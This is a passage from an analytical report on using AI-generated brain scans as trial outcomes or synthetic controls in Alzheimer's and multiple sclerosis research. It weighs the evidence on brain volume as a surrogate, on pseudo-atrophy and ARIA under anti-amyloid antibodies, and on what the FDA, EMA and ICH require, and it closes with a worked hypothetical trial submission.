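The matched controls gave the right direction for the treatment effect on both tests. Some versions overstated the benefit, by up to 18% on the general test and 30% on the animal-naming test. These figures are for one way of measuring similarity between people. Wu and colleagues could judge the agreement only because they had the real controls. Six months is a short time for people without dementia, so their untreated scores were probably easy to predict. A two-year trial in patients losing brain tissue at very different rates would be a harder test.

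In Europe, the SYNTHIA project is studying synthetic data in several diseases. Researchers from the Fraunhofer research organisation and Gates Ventures lead its Alzheimer's work, which examines, among other things, whether synthetic data made from several long-running cohort studies can form realistic control groups for real trials. The project's data include genetic tests, fluid samples, cognitive tests and brain scans. Separately, the project plans to test whether adding synthetic MRI scans to real ones improves a model that estimates the age of a person's brain. One of SYNTHIA's hopes is to reduce reliance on placebo groups, but its description of the Alzheimer's work contains no results.

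No published trial appears to have counted generated follow-up scans as outcomes, but Puglisi and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that BrLP could simulate how participants' brains would have changed without treatment, which might reduce the need for control groups. Their selection test does not support this use, because it measures whether BrLP ranks people in roughly the right order. A generator could rank everyone perfectly and still underestimate each person's loss by half a point. That error would not harm enrichment, but it would bias every comparison with a generated control group.

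The AMARANTH re-analysis used a model's score as an outcome. Vaghari and colleagues recalculated their prognostic score after two years and found that 60% of the slow progressors on placebo had moved into the rapid group, compared with 33% of those on the higher dose of lanabecestat. They interpret this as further evidence that the drug slowed decline. Welchman and Kourtzi suggest that such scores could serve as trial endpoints. But amyloid makes up about half the weight in the score, and lanabecestat lowers amyloid. The drug could therefore keep people in the slow group even if their brains and memory were deteriorating as fast as on placebo.

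## What randomised trials show about brain volume as an endpoint

Like the prognostic score in the AMARANTH re-analysis, brain volume can change in response to a drug without showing whether the patient is better or worse off. In large randomised trials, the anti-amyloid antibodies lecanemab and donanemab slowed cognitive decline, yet people who took them lost more brain volume than people on placebo. Researchers still disagree about what caused the extra loss, but a generator trained only on untreated people would not have predicted it.

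### What makes a surrogate valid

Many trials that change medical practice directly measure how patients feel, function or survive. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that such trials need substantial resources, which gives researchers a strong incentive to look for alternatives that need fewer. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner or varies less between people.

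The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* sets two conditions for a valid surrogate. The first is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. Brain volume meets this condition in Alzheimer's disease. Tonietto, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) found in *Volume change with gantenerumab* that in the placebo groups of two trials of gantenerumab, another anti-amyloid antibody, each additional 1% of cortical volume lost was associated with a worsening of about 0.73 points on the CDR-SB.

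The second condition is that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome. If a drug changes brain volume by $\alpha_j$ relative to placebo in trial $j$, and changes a clinical score by $\beta_j$, researchers can fit

$$\beta_j = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1\alpha_j + u_j$$

across many trials. Brain volume is a good surrogate if the trials lie close to this line, so that the errors $u_j$ are small. One trial supplies only one point, however many patients it has. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* therefore calls for a meta-analysis of several randomised trials. The line may also differ between types of drug, a possibility that *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* builds into its statistical models.

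A marker can correlate with a disease even if a treatment that improves the marker doesn't reduce the disease. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, and hormone replacement therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol. But in a randomised trial, the therapy increased the number of cardiac events.

A generated scan adds a step to this reasoning. Investigators must first infer the patient's real brain volume from the generated scan, then infer the drug's benefit from that volume. Validating brain volume as a surrogate would support only the second inference.

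### Clinical and volume effects across 35 trials

Ten Kate, Barkhof and Schwarz (2023), in *Consistency between Treatment Effects on Clinical and Brain Atrophy Outcomes*, collected 35 trials of 26 treatments for Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. For each trial, they calculated how much the treatment slowed clinical decline and volume change, each as a fraction of the change in the control group. They then paired every clinical result with every volume result from the same trial.

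| | Antibodies that remove amyloid | All other treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of results | 33 | 152 |
| Both effects in the same direction | 27% | 61% |
| Same direction, counting only larger effects | 14% | 80% |
| Compatible with equal slowing of both | 39% | 90% |

The 90% in the last row overstates how good a surrogate brain volume is, because many of the treatments did little and a small trial with wide confidence intervals is compatible with almost any result. The 80% for larger effects is better evidence that volume and symptoms usually respond together, though it comes from only 49 pairs, and a single trial could supply up to nine of them.

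Among the antibodies that remove amyloid, the disagreement depended on the brain region. Results were compatible with equal slowing in 10 of 11 pairs for the hippocampus, 3 of 11 for the whole brain and none of 11 for the ventricles. The review, which ended its search in December 2022, included only four trials of these antibodies, but the larger trials published since then show the same pattern.

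### Slower decline with greater volume loss

*Accelerated Brain Volume Loss Caused by Anti–β-Amyloid Drugs* (Alves, Kalinowski and Ayton, 2023) pooled 31 trials. People on lecanemab lost 5.2 millilitres more brain volume than people on placebo (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 8.1), a 36% greater loss. For donanemab, the extra loss was 4.6 millilitres (1.6 to 7.6), or 23%. The lecanemab estimate is approximate because the phase 3 trial had not reported baseline volumes, so Alves and colleagues took them from another study.

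*Brain volume change following amyloid-beta immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* (Belder, Boche and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for individual phase 3 trials. The table also includes its figures for verubecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme needed to make amyloid.

| Drug | Extra loss of brain volume (ml) | Extra growth of ventricles (ml) | Clinical decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | 4.1 | 1.8 | Slowed |
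| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 6.7 | 3 | Slowed |
| Gantenerumab (GRADUATE I) | 4.2 | 5 | No significant benefit |
| Verubecestat | 4.8 | 0.4 | No benefit |

Compared with placebo, lecanemab, gantenerumab and verubecestat caused almost the same extra loss of whole-brain volume, but only lecanemab slowed clinical decline. A doctor who saw only the whole-brain results could not have told which drug worked.

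The hippocampus shrank by 0.02 millilitres less on both lecanemab and donanemab than on placebo, and by 0.015 millilitres more on verubecestat. Hippocampal volume may therefore be a better surrogate than whole-brain volume, although this comparison rests on a few trials and very small differences.

Fox, Charil and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from lecanemab's developer, Eisai, analysed scans from 1,311 participants in Clarity AD in *"Paradoxical" Cerebral Volume Changes in Anti‐Amyloid Immunotherapy Trials*. They too found slower hippocampal atrophy but greater whole-brain volume loss on lecanemab. The volume loss was not associated with worse clinical scores or with higher levels of proteins released by damaged nerve cells. In 342 people who also had PET scans, the brain regions that lost volume on lecanemab tended to be those that had lost amyloid. The results were published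 as a conference abstract that does not give the volumes or the size of these associations.

### Separating ARIA from amyloid removal

Anti-amyloid antibodies can cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which include swelling or leaked fluid in the brain (ARIA-E) and bleeding (ARIA-H). Alves and colleagues found that drugs and doses that caused more ARIA-E also caused more enlargement of the ventricles, with a correlation of 0.86. But the drugs that caused more ARIA-E also removed more amyloid, so comparing trials could not separate the effect of ARIA-E on the ventricles from the effect of amyloid removal.

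Tonietto and colleagues could compare individual participants. They used scans from 1,548 people in the two gantenerumab trials, 762 of whom received placebo. Among those who received the drug, 208 developed ARIA-E and 578 did not. The table shows the average change in each treated group relative to placebo after 116 weeks.

| Region | Treated, no ARIA-E | Treated, with ARIA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | −0.52% | −0.48% |
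| White matter | −0.44% | −0.27% (not significant) |
| Lateral ventricles | +5.6% | +13.9% |
| Fluid around the outside of the brain | +0.4% (not significant) | −1.1% |

People with ARIA-E lost no more brain tissue than other treated people, but their ventricles grew much more. The fluid space around their brains grew less, and the total amount of fluid was about the same in both groups. Tonietto and colleagues conclude that ARIA-E is linked to a shift of fluid from the outside of the brain into the ventricles. In a study that measured atrophy by ventricular size, this shift would have looked like tissue loss.

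Tissue loss seemed to follow amyloid removal. Regions that lost more amyloid also lost more volume, with a correlation of 0.77, but the confidence interval was wide (0.19 to 0.95) and only 213 participants had repeated amyloid scans. Amyloid removal also does not explain the whole pattern. White matter contains little amyloid but shrank more on the drug, while the cerebellum shrank less.

Randomisation does not make people with and without ARIA-E comparable, because ARIA-E develops after treatment begins. For example, 84% of those who developed it carried the APOE4 risk gene, compared with 60% of the other treated participants. The results were similar when the researchers analysed people with none, one or two copies of the gene separately.

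### The case for pseudo-atrophy

Pseudo-atrophy is a loss of brain volume on a scan that is not caused by a loss of nerve cells. Belder and colleagues propose the name "amyloid-removal related pseudo-atrophy" for the volume loss seen with antibodies that remove amyloid. They note that solanezumab and crenezumab, two antibodies that did not significantly reduce amyloid on PET, caused no extra volume loss. The hippocampus was also spared, whereas accelerated Alzheimer's disease should have shrunk it most.

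Blood and spinal fluid tests mostly suggest that the antibodies are not toxic to nerve fibres. Damaged fibres leak a protein called neurofilament light, so a toxic drug should raise its level. In most of the antibody trials, the level stayed stable or fell. In the phase 3 donanemab trial, it was higher in the donanemab group than in the placebo group at 24 weeks, but lower at 52 and 76 weeks.

Belder and colleagues also calculate that plaques take up enough room to explain the loss. In post-mortem studies of people with Alzheimer's disease, plaques filled about 6 to 8% of the cortex. That amounts to 2 to 3% of whole-brain volume, while the extra loss in the trials was below 1%. Besides amyloid, a plaque contains other proteins, damaged nerve fibres and fluid, and immune cells gather around it. All of these could shrink or disappear once the amyloid has gone.

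The timing of the loss may also be reassuring. In comments published with Alzforum's *What About the Brain Shrinkage Seen with Aβ Removal?* (2023), Nick Fox of University College London said that verubecestat's effect had appeared within 13 weeks and then stopped growing. He was objecting to a projection by Alves and colleagues that people with mild cognitive impairment on anti-amyloid drugs would reach brain volumes typical of Alzheimer's dementia about eight months early. The projection assumes that the drugs speed up volume loss at a constant rate for years.

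In *Cumulative cognitive benefits and brain volume change with anti-amyloid therapies*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues pooled seven trials of aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab with 6,479 participants. They estimated that brain volume loss slowed from about 9.4 cubic centimetres a year at the start of the trials to 2.8 by the end. Each extra cubic centimetre of loss was associated with 0.0975 points less worsening on the CDR-SB. This association can't show that the volume loss was harmless, because their method in effect divides the drugs' clinical benefit by their effect on volume, so any side effect that accompanied the benefit would appear helpful.

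### The case for possible harm

Alves and Ayton (2026), in *Missing tissue, missing data*, reject the explanation from plaque volume. An Alzheimer's brain contains only about 6.5 milligrams of amyloid protein. At a density of 1.35 grams per millilitre, that would occupy

$$\frac{0.0065\ \text{g}}{1.35\ \text{g/ml}} \approx 0.0048\ \text{ml}$$

according to *Evaluating clinical meaningfulness of anti-β-amyloid therapies amidst amyloid-related imaging abnormalities concern*, about a thousandth of the extra volume lost on donanemab. Alves and Ayton argue that the rest of the plaque would have to take up a thousand times as much room as the amyloid.

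This calculation, even if right, does not rule out the one by Belder and colleagues. According to their post-mortem figures, plaques fill 20 to 30 millilitres of a 1,000-millilitre brain, and nearly all of that volume is material other than amyloid protein. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether that other material disappears with the amyloid. Alves and Ayton cite a post-mortem study in which treatment had cleared plaques only from the outermost layer of the cortex. Such limited clearance would leave much less space to collapse.

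They also object that amyloid disappears from PET scans about six months before the extra volume loss becomes detectable, and that some of the loss occurs in white matter. Reduced inflammation does not easily explain the shrinkage, because drugs that cause more ARIA, an inflammatory reaction, also cause greater volume changes. The only study to have counted nerve cells after anti-amyloid treatment found increased loss of these cells in people who had received AN1792, an early vaccine. Belder and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have removed cells that were already sick.

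Without claiming to have proved harm, Alves and Ayton argue that Alzheimer's researchers should keep to their normal interpretation of volume loss as neurodegeneration until data show otherwise. Lon Schneider of the University of Southern California wrote to Alzforum that if the scans had shown the opposite result, "we would be celebrating increased MRI volume as neuroprotection".

Drug companies already hold much of the data that could settle the question. Alves and Ayton want them to compare volume loss in people with and without ARIA, between carriers and non-carriers of APOE4, and across brain regions. Tonietto and colleagues published much of this analysis for gantenerumab seven months later, and their results make it less likely that ARIA-E causes lasting tissue loss. The results do not settle the matter for lecanemab or donanemab, the two drugs that patients now take. Three of the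 seven researchers work for Roche, gantenerumab's developer, and Fox and Belder also co-wrote the paper.

The pseudo-atrophy explanation fits the changes in the ventricles and hippocampus well, but it doesn't explain those in the white matter. Brain volume is an unreliable surrogate for these drugs under either explanation, because a drug can shrink the brain while helping the patient if Belder and colleagues are right, or slow symptoms for 18 months while damaging tissue if Alves and Ayton's concern is correct.

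### What a generator would predict for a treated patient

Suppose a participant taking lecanemab in Clarity AD misses the final scan, and the team generates one with a model trained on untreated people. At best, the model would predict the average loss in the placebo group, 17.7 millilitres. The treated group lost 21.8 millilitres on average, so the generated scan would understate the loss by about a fifth. It would also show slightly too much shrinkage of the hippocampus. Counting many such scans as real would make both effects of the drug look smaller, including the extra loss of brain volume, which might be a sign of harm.

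The team might try to correct the prediction by adding the drug's expected effect, as in the virtual treatment group that Akbarialiabad and colleagues describe. Lecanemab slowed clinical decline by 27%. Ten Kate and colleagues note that sample-size calculations often assume equal slowing of clinical decline and atrophy. On that assumption, the predicted loss would be

$$17.7 \times (1 - 0.27) = 12.9\ \text{ml}$$

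The corrected scan would show treated people losing 4.8 millilitres less than people on placebo, but they lost 4.1 millilitres more, so the correction has the wrong sign and makes the prediction worse.

A generator can also get the direction of change wrong within one person's scan. In the gantenerumab placebo group, the ventricles and the fluid space around the brain tended to grow together, so a model trained on untreated people would learn to enlarge both. At 48 weeks, many participants who had developed ARIA-E had larger ventricles but a smaller fluid space around the brain than at baseline, a combination the model could not learn from any number of untreated brains.

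Generated controls avoid this problem, because the model only has to predict what happens without the drug. But the extra loss on lecanemab was only about 0.4% of brain volume. If the model overestimated untreated loss by the same amount, the trial would show no difference between the groups, hiding the possible safety signal.

### Training on treated patients

A developer could train a generator on both groups of a finished trial, with treatment as an input. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, the model could learn how brains with similar baseline scans changed on the drug and on placebo. The model could then help fill gaps in a later study of the same drug, at the same dose and in similar patients, provided the team also corrected its predictions with real scans.

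Nobody could check the model's estimate of the drug's effect on one person. As Tonietto and colleagues explain, each participant receives either the drug or placebo, so trials cannot show the drug's net effect on an individual. The model could only estimate the average effect in similar people. Developers would also need the scans themselves, and companies have been slow to release even summaries of them.

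For a new drug, the generator would have to be trained on data from other drugs, and the trials so far show that its predictions could be badly wrong. Aducanumab removed a lot of amyloid without a significant difference in whole-brain volume, so a generator trained on its trials would not have predicted the extra 6.7 millilitres lost on donanemab. A generator trained on the verubecestat trial would have predicted faster hippocampal loss and almost no extra growth of the ventricles, whereas lecanemab and donanemab slowed hippocampal loss and clearly enlarged the ventricles.

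Even a modified version of the same antibody can have different effects. Trontinemab is gantenerumab attached to a fragment that carries it across capillary walls into the brain. Van Etten, Mahinrad and colleagues (2026), in *Amyloid‐related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) in anti‐amyloid therapies for Alzheimer's disease*, report that ARIA appears to be infrequent with trontinemab in early data. In the gantenerumab analysis, about a quarter of the treated people had developed ARIA-E. A generator trained on gantenerumab scans would probably predict too much swelling for trontinemab, so the drug's developers would have to scan people who take it to learn what it does to the brain.

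### Bleeding, swelling and other new findings

Follow-up scans in these trials also protect the participants. In Clarity AD, 12.6% of people on lecanemab developed ARIA-E and 17.3% developed ARIA-H. The figures for donanemab in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 were 24% and 31%. According to van Etten and colleagues, about three-quarters of ARIA cases caused no symptoms and were found on scheduled scans. Doctors may suspend the drug when they find ARIA, even if the patient feels well. About 1 to 2% of cases have led to permanent disability or death.

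The timing of the scans matters because ARIA-E usually disappears within three to four months. The American prescribing information for donanemab recommends scans before the second, third, fourth and seventh infusions. For lecanemab, the US Food and Drug Administration added a scan between the second and third infusions after a review identified two deaths from early ARIA-E.

A scan predicted from baseline cannot show whether any of this has happened. It could at most reflect the patient's risk. For example, people with two copies of APOE4 are about 2.5 to 5 times as likely to develop ARIA-E as people with none. Suppose 240 of 1,000 treated patients develop ARIA-E, and a generator reproduces the overall rate but cannot distinguish patients by risk. If it draws swelling on 240 scans at random, about 58 of them will belong to patients who have it. About 182 affected patients will get a scan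 without swelling, and as many unaffected patients will get one with it. If the generator instead shows each person's most likely outcome, which is no swelling, it will miss all 240.

New strokes and tumours pose the same problem. A generator might draw a plausible stroke in a brain with diseased blood vessels, but it has no information about whether a stroke occurred or where.

Most follow-up generators also produce the wrong kind of image for detecting ARIA. They make T1-weighted scans, which show anatomy well, but trials use FLAIR scans to look for swelling, T2*-weighted scans to look for traces of blood, and diffusion scans to distinguish swelling from a recent stroke.

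A team could keep all the safety scans and generate only the scans used to measure volume. This would be safer but save very little. Van Etten and colleagues list a three-dimensional T1-weighted scan in the standard set for these trials because it helps radiologists align images from different dates, so a participant who is already in the scanner for a safety check can have a real volume measurement at almost no extra cost.

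Control participants also need real scans for safety reasons. Small brain bleeds are common in older people who take no anti-amyloid drug. In the gantenerumab trials, new ARIA-H without ARIA-E was about as common on placebo as on the drug. If the control group's follow-up scans had been generated, the researchers could not have learned this from the trials and might have blamed gantenerumab for all of these bleeds.

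### Multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis trials have long used brain volume loss as an outcome, and doctors in that field already know about pseudo-atrophy. Belder and colleagues describe how strong anti-inflammatory drugs such as natalizumab speed up volume loss at first, presumably because inflammation subsides or fluid leaves the tissue, and slow it later. Fox told Alzforum that this early loss did not imply a worse outcome for patients. Nobody has yet shown that volume loss on anti-amyloid antibodies eventually becomes slower than on placebo.

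Multiple sclerosis is therefore a useful test of whether generated scans are a problem only because brain volume is a doubtful surrogate. In a hypothetical trial, untreated patients lose 0.6% of brain volume a year. Patients on a drug lose 1.2% in the first year and then 0.3% a year, half the usual rate. A generator trained on untreated people would show half the treated patients' real loss after one year. After three years it would match the real total of 1.8%, but only by coincidence, and after four years it would show too much loss.

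Researchers can allow for pseudo-atrophy by taking a second scan after the first year and measuring later loss from there. In this example, the drug group loses 0.6% between the first and third years, half of the 1.2% that untreated people lose. If the team replaces the one-year scan with a generated one, it starts from a predicted loss of 0.6% instead of the real 1.2%. The loss over the next two years then appears to be

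$$1.8\% - 0.6\% = 1.2\%$$

The drug seems to have no effect, even though it halved the rate of brain volume loss, because the generated scan left out the drug's early effect. This error would remain even if brain volume were a perfect surrogate for disability from the second year onwards.

A generator trained on patients taking natalizumab might learn the early drop and the later slowing. That could make it useful for filling gaps in studies of natalizumab, but a new drug might reduce inflammation faster, more slowly or not at all. Trials in multiple sclerosis also count new lesions, which are patches of damage that have appeared since the previous scan. A model could estimate their number from the baseline scan, but it would be forecasting the disease without the new drug, and preventing new lesions is one of the drug's main purposes.

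## What regulators have asked for and accepted

A sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) can propose counting generated scans as outcomes, but a regulator decides whether the result justifies approving a drug. Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) appears to have published rules specifically for generated follow-up scans. Their general rules on AI, missing data and endpoints still apply, although several of the FDA's documents are drafts.

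### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The most relevant document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office work (such as drafting a submission) that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A generated scan that supplies a trial outcome therefore falls within its scope.

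The FDA wants sponsors to show that a model is credible for a particular context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. Sponsors describe what the model will predict, how they will use the output and what other evidence they will use with it. Under this approach, the FDA would judge whether BrLP is credible enough for a particular use, such as filling in missing hippocampal volumes in one trial, rather than judge BrLP in general.

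How much evidence the sponsor needs depends on the model risk, which combines model influence (how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the results of a wrong answer would be). The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which stay in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. For Drug B, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A mistake could still harm patients, but the measurements make the model's influence low, so the risk is medium.

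The measurements help in the second example because they check the quantity the model estimates. Real follow-up scans of randomly chosen participants could provide the same check in a trial that used generated scans.

The draft sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible.
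5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

In late July 2026, the US health department's website still listed the FDA guidance as a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfied the law. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, but that figure covers all kinds of AI.

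The FDA's drug centre updated its non-binding list of planned guidance in July 2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the 85 documents on the list include a new supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Software assurance means checking that a program reliably does what its makers intended. A generator could pass every such check and still predict too little atrophy, so the supplement may contain little about generated outcomes.

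The FDA and the EMA have agreed on ten principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, developers should define a clear context of use, validate in proportion to risk, and test performance with data and measures that suit the purpose. They should also document where data came from and how they processed it, in enough detail for others to trace and verify. A trial dataset that did not distinguish generated scans from real ones would not meet this last principle. The principles contain no numerical limits, and the agencies describe them as a foundation for developing good practice.

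### What the EMA qualified in 2022

Advocates of digital twins often mention that the EMA has qualified PROCOVA, the method that uses each participant's predicted outcome as a covariate. Qualification is a formal opinion that a method is acceptable for a stated use in drug development. The EMA's committee for human medicines accepts PROCOVA, in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), for the primary analysis of randomised phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score or a volume.

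Under the opinion, the prediction can use only data collected at or before baseline. The sponsor must fix the model in advance, including the weight of every input, and must develop it on data independent of the trial. The sponsor should also show that the prediction is likely to do better than ordinary adjustment for a few baseline measurements. This could be difficult to show for a brain-scan generator, because a plain regression identified fast progressors slightly better than BrLP's scans did.

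If the sponsor wants to enrol fewer people on the strength of the prediction, it has to allow for the possibility that the model will do worse in the new trial. Unlearn.AI, the company that applied for the opinion, proposed multiplying the expected correlation $r$ by a factor $\lambda$. The reduction in the number of participants is then roughly

$$(\lambda r)^2$$

As a rule of thumb, the factor $\lambda$ can be close to 1 if developers have tested the model extensively on outside data, but might be 0.5 if they built and tested it on the same dataset. With a correlation of 0.4, a factor of 0.9 allows a 13% smaller trial, while a factor of 0.5 allows only a 4% smaller one. The EMA regards such factors as a guide that may not cover every uncertainty. It also requires the trial to remain large enough for its other purposes, including detecting side effects.

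The EMA did not qualify any prediction model or any procedure for building one. It left both to each sponsor, partly because models trained on past patients may fail when treatment changes. This has become a practical problem in Alzheimer's disease, where some people in a future control group may already take lecanemab or donanemab. Kusiak and colleagues' abstract on Unlearn.AI's digital twins correctly describes the statistical method as qualified, but the qualification does not cover the program that generates the twins.

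In the public consultation, the drug company MSD objected that different sponsors could build different models from the same data and reach different conclusions. The EMA replied in *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022) that this applies to all model-based analyses that use external data, and that it was not qualifying any approach to prognostic modelling. A statisticians' society complained that the document under consultation read like marketing, and the EMA added a statement that it did not mean to single out PROCOVA as the method to use.

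The EMA could accept the method without approving a model because a bad prediction used as a covariate only reduces precision. Errors in generated outcomes can do more damage than that, so the EMA's opinion doesn't cover such outcomes, and a regulator would have to assess the model itself.

The EMA's opinion does not propose using predictions from baseline to fill in missing outcomes for patients who drop out, although its criticism of one analysis might seem to favour doing so. Unlearn.AI supported its application by re-analysing an Alzheimer's trial but left out the patients who had dropped out, which the EMA said "would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes". The agency normally expects the primary analysis to include everyone who was randomised, which requires a justified way of handling missing outcomes.

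Developers have also asked about covariates derived from images. Slides from a science day of the Dutch medicines regulator, CBG-MEB (2023), list a 2021 request about a deep-learning model's predictions from microscope images of tumours. The applicants asked under what conditions they should be allowed to use these predictions to adjust the analysis of randomised trials in mesothelioma and liver cancer. They proposed to keep every patient's real outcome.

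### Missing scans and the question a trial asks

The main international guideline on missing outcomes is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry write common guidelines. The addendum is final, unlike the FDA's AI guidance.

An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial aims to estimate. To define one, the sponsor has to decide how to handle events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means, such as stopping the drug or starting another. ICH calls these intercurrent events and distinguishes them from missing data. A participant who stops the drug but still comes for the final scan has no missing data, but one who leaves the study before a scan the trial needed does.

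Many trials estimate the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people keep taking it, which ICH calls a treatment policy strategy. Suppose someone in such a trial takes the drug for six months, stops because of side effects and misses the scan at month 18. The trial needs this person's brain volume after six months on the drug and a year off it. Even an accurate generator trained on untreated people would instead estimate the volume expected without treatment.

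For a person who stopped both taking the drug and attending visits, ICH suggests that a model could use data from others who stopped the drug but kept attending visits. It also allows the analysis to use the person's own measurements after baseline. A standard statistical imputation could therefore use the person's scans from months 6 and 12, which may already show an effect of the drug. A generator that starts from the baseline scan does not use those later scans.

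Predictions for untreated people suit some questions better. If a participant on placebo begins taking an approved antibody at month 9, a real scan at month 18 will show the antibody's effects, but the sponsor might want to know how the participant would have fared without it. ICH calls this a hypothetical strategy, and a generator trained on untreated people is at least designed to predict that outcome. ICH accepts that such questions can matter to regulators, but says that people who did not need the extra medicine provide information about them "only under strong assumptions". The sponsor would have to assume that, without the antibody, the participant would have declined like similar people who did not start it.

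ICH states that measurements after a participant dies do not exist, and that analysts generally should not treat them as missing. A generator will still produce a month-18 scan for someone who died at month 10, because it receives only the baseline data and a target date. A sponsor that filled every gap automatically would therefore include brain volumes for dates after participants had died.

ICH also expects a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion still holds if the assumptions are wrong. In one version, called a tipping-point analysis, the statistician makes the assumed outcomes of the missing participants gradually worse until the trial's conclusion changes, then considers whether outcomes that bad are plausible. ICH warns that an analysis might not be acceptable for decision-making if the sponsor cannot thoroughly explore the effect of its assumptions.

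### Control groups, selection and endpoints

A trial with a synthetic control arm resembles an externally controlled trial, which compares treated participants with people from outside the trial. The FDA set out its position in *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), which was still a draft in March 2026. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*, the agency wants sponsors to choose the outside group and the method of analysis before the trial starts. Sponsors should first consider whether the design could separate the drug's effect from everything else that affects the outcome.

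Sponsors can apply the first recommendation to generated controls by fixing the generator, its settings and the number of runs in advance. The second is much harder to satisfy, because the generator's average error would have to be smaller than the drug effect the trial is designed to detect. A conventional external control group at least has real follow-up scans that a reviewer can inspect, whereas generated controls provide only predictions.

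Enrichment faces fewer obstacles because every participant's outcome is still measured. ICH accepts that some estimands may benefit from an enrichment design, and *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* (Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues, 2022) lists enrichment among the normal uses of biomarkers in trials. A developer could ask the EMA to qualify predicted atrophy as a biomarker for selecting participants. The FDA has a similar route for tools that use AI to evaluate patients. For either agency, the developer would have to show that the prediction works in the population that future trials will recruit.

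The FDA's 2018 guidance on imaging endpoints covers how trials acquire, interpret and store images, all of which presupposes a real scan. Trials already use AI to measure real scans, for example by outlining the hippocampus. A radiologist can correct such an outline on a real or generated scan, but can't tell from a generated scan whether the participant's hippocampus is really that size.

A sponsor would also have to justify brain volume as an endpoint, even if every scan were real. FDA's *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), which the FDA still listed as a draft guidance in July 2026, describes two routes to approval. Traditional approval can rest on a direct measure of benefit to patients or on a validated surrogate. Accelerated approval can rest on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and companies have had to confirm the benefit in later trials. The draft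 gives the example of a reduction in amyloid on PET scans, which the FDA has accepted for antibodies against amyloid, but does not mention brain volume.

The FDA adds that sponsors should not assume that a surrogate accepted for one product or population will be acceptable for another. This is sensible because antibodies that slow cognitive decline have also increased brain volume loss. For people with no symptoms yet, the agency would find an effect more persuasive if several biomarkers agreed. Measuring the volumes of the hippocampus, cortex and ventricles on one generated scan would add little support, because the same model produced all three. If the model underestimates disease progression, all three may look too healthy.

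### An invented submission

Suppose a company runs a pivotal trial, one meant to support approval, of a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. It randomises 600 people to the drug and 600 to placebo and seeks accelerated approval based on loss of hippocampal volume after 18 months. The final scan is missing for 150 people on the drug and 90 on placebo. The company uses a model trained on untreated people to generate the 240 missing scans from the participants' baseline scans, then analyses them together with the 960 real final scans.

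In step 1, the company would have to ask a more precise question than "Does the drug slow atrophy?" It would have to state whether it wants to estimate the effect in everyone assigned to the drug or, for example, the effect if nobody had taken another treatment. It would also need to record why each of the 240 scans is missing, because a predicted scan might suit someone on placebo who moved abroad but has no meaning for someone who died.

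**Step 2 defines the context of use.** The model's role is to supply 240 hippocampal volumes. The scope includes the other evidence used with them: 960 real scans, cognitive test results and perhaps scans from earlier visits. The company would have to specify whether it will treat each generated volume as an observation or use several versions of each to represent uncertainty.

**Step 3, the model risk.** The consequence of a wrong decision is high, because patients could receive a drug that does not work or that damages the brain. The company might argue that the model's influence is low, since 80% of the scans are real. A tipping-point analysis tests that argument. Suppose that the participants with real scans lost 2.6% of hippocampal volume on the drug and 3.0% on placebo, and that the generated scans show an average loss of 3.0% in both groups. The average in the drug group becomes

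$$0.75 \times 2.6\% + 0.25 \times 3.0\% = 2.7\%$$

and the estimated benefit is 0.3 points. If real losses have an SD of 2 points and generated ones an SD of 1, as in the earlier examples, the standard error is about 0.107 points, so any difference above 0.21 is statistically significant.

Adding the generated scans reduced the benefit from 0.4 to 0.3 points, which the company could call cautious, but the trial's success still depends on the generator's predictions for the 150 missing people on the drug. If they actually lost $d$ points more than predicted, the benefit falls to $0.3 - 0.25d$ and stops being significant when $d$ reaches about 0.36. The true tipping point is lower, because the standard error treats predictions as observations. Even at 0.36, the result depends on whether these people lost 3.0% or 3.4% of their hippocampal volume, and the model's prediction is the only evidence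 of this in the analysis. The FDA gives no formula for influence, but it would be hard to call the model's influence here low.

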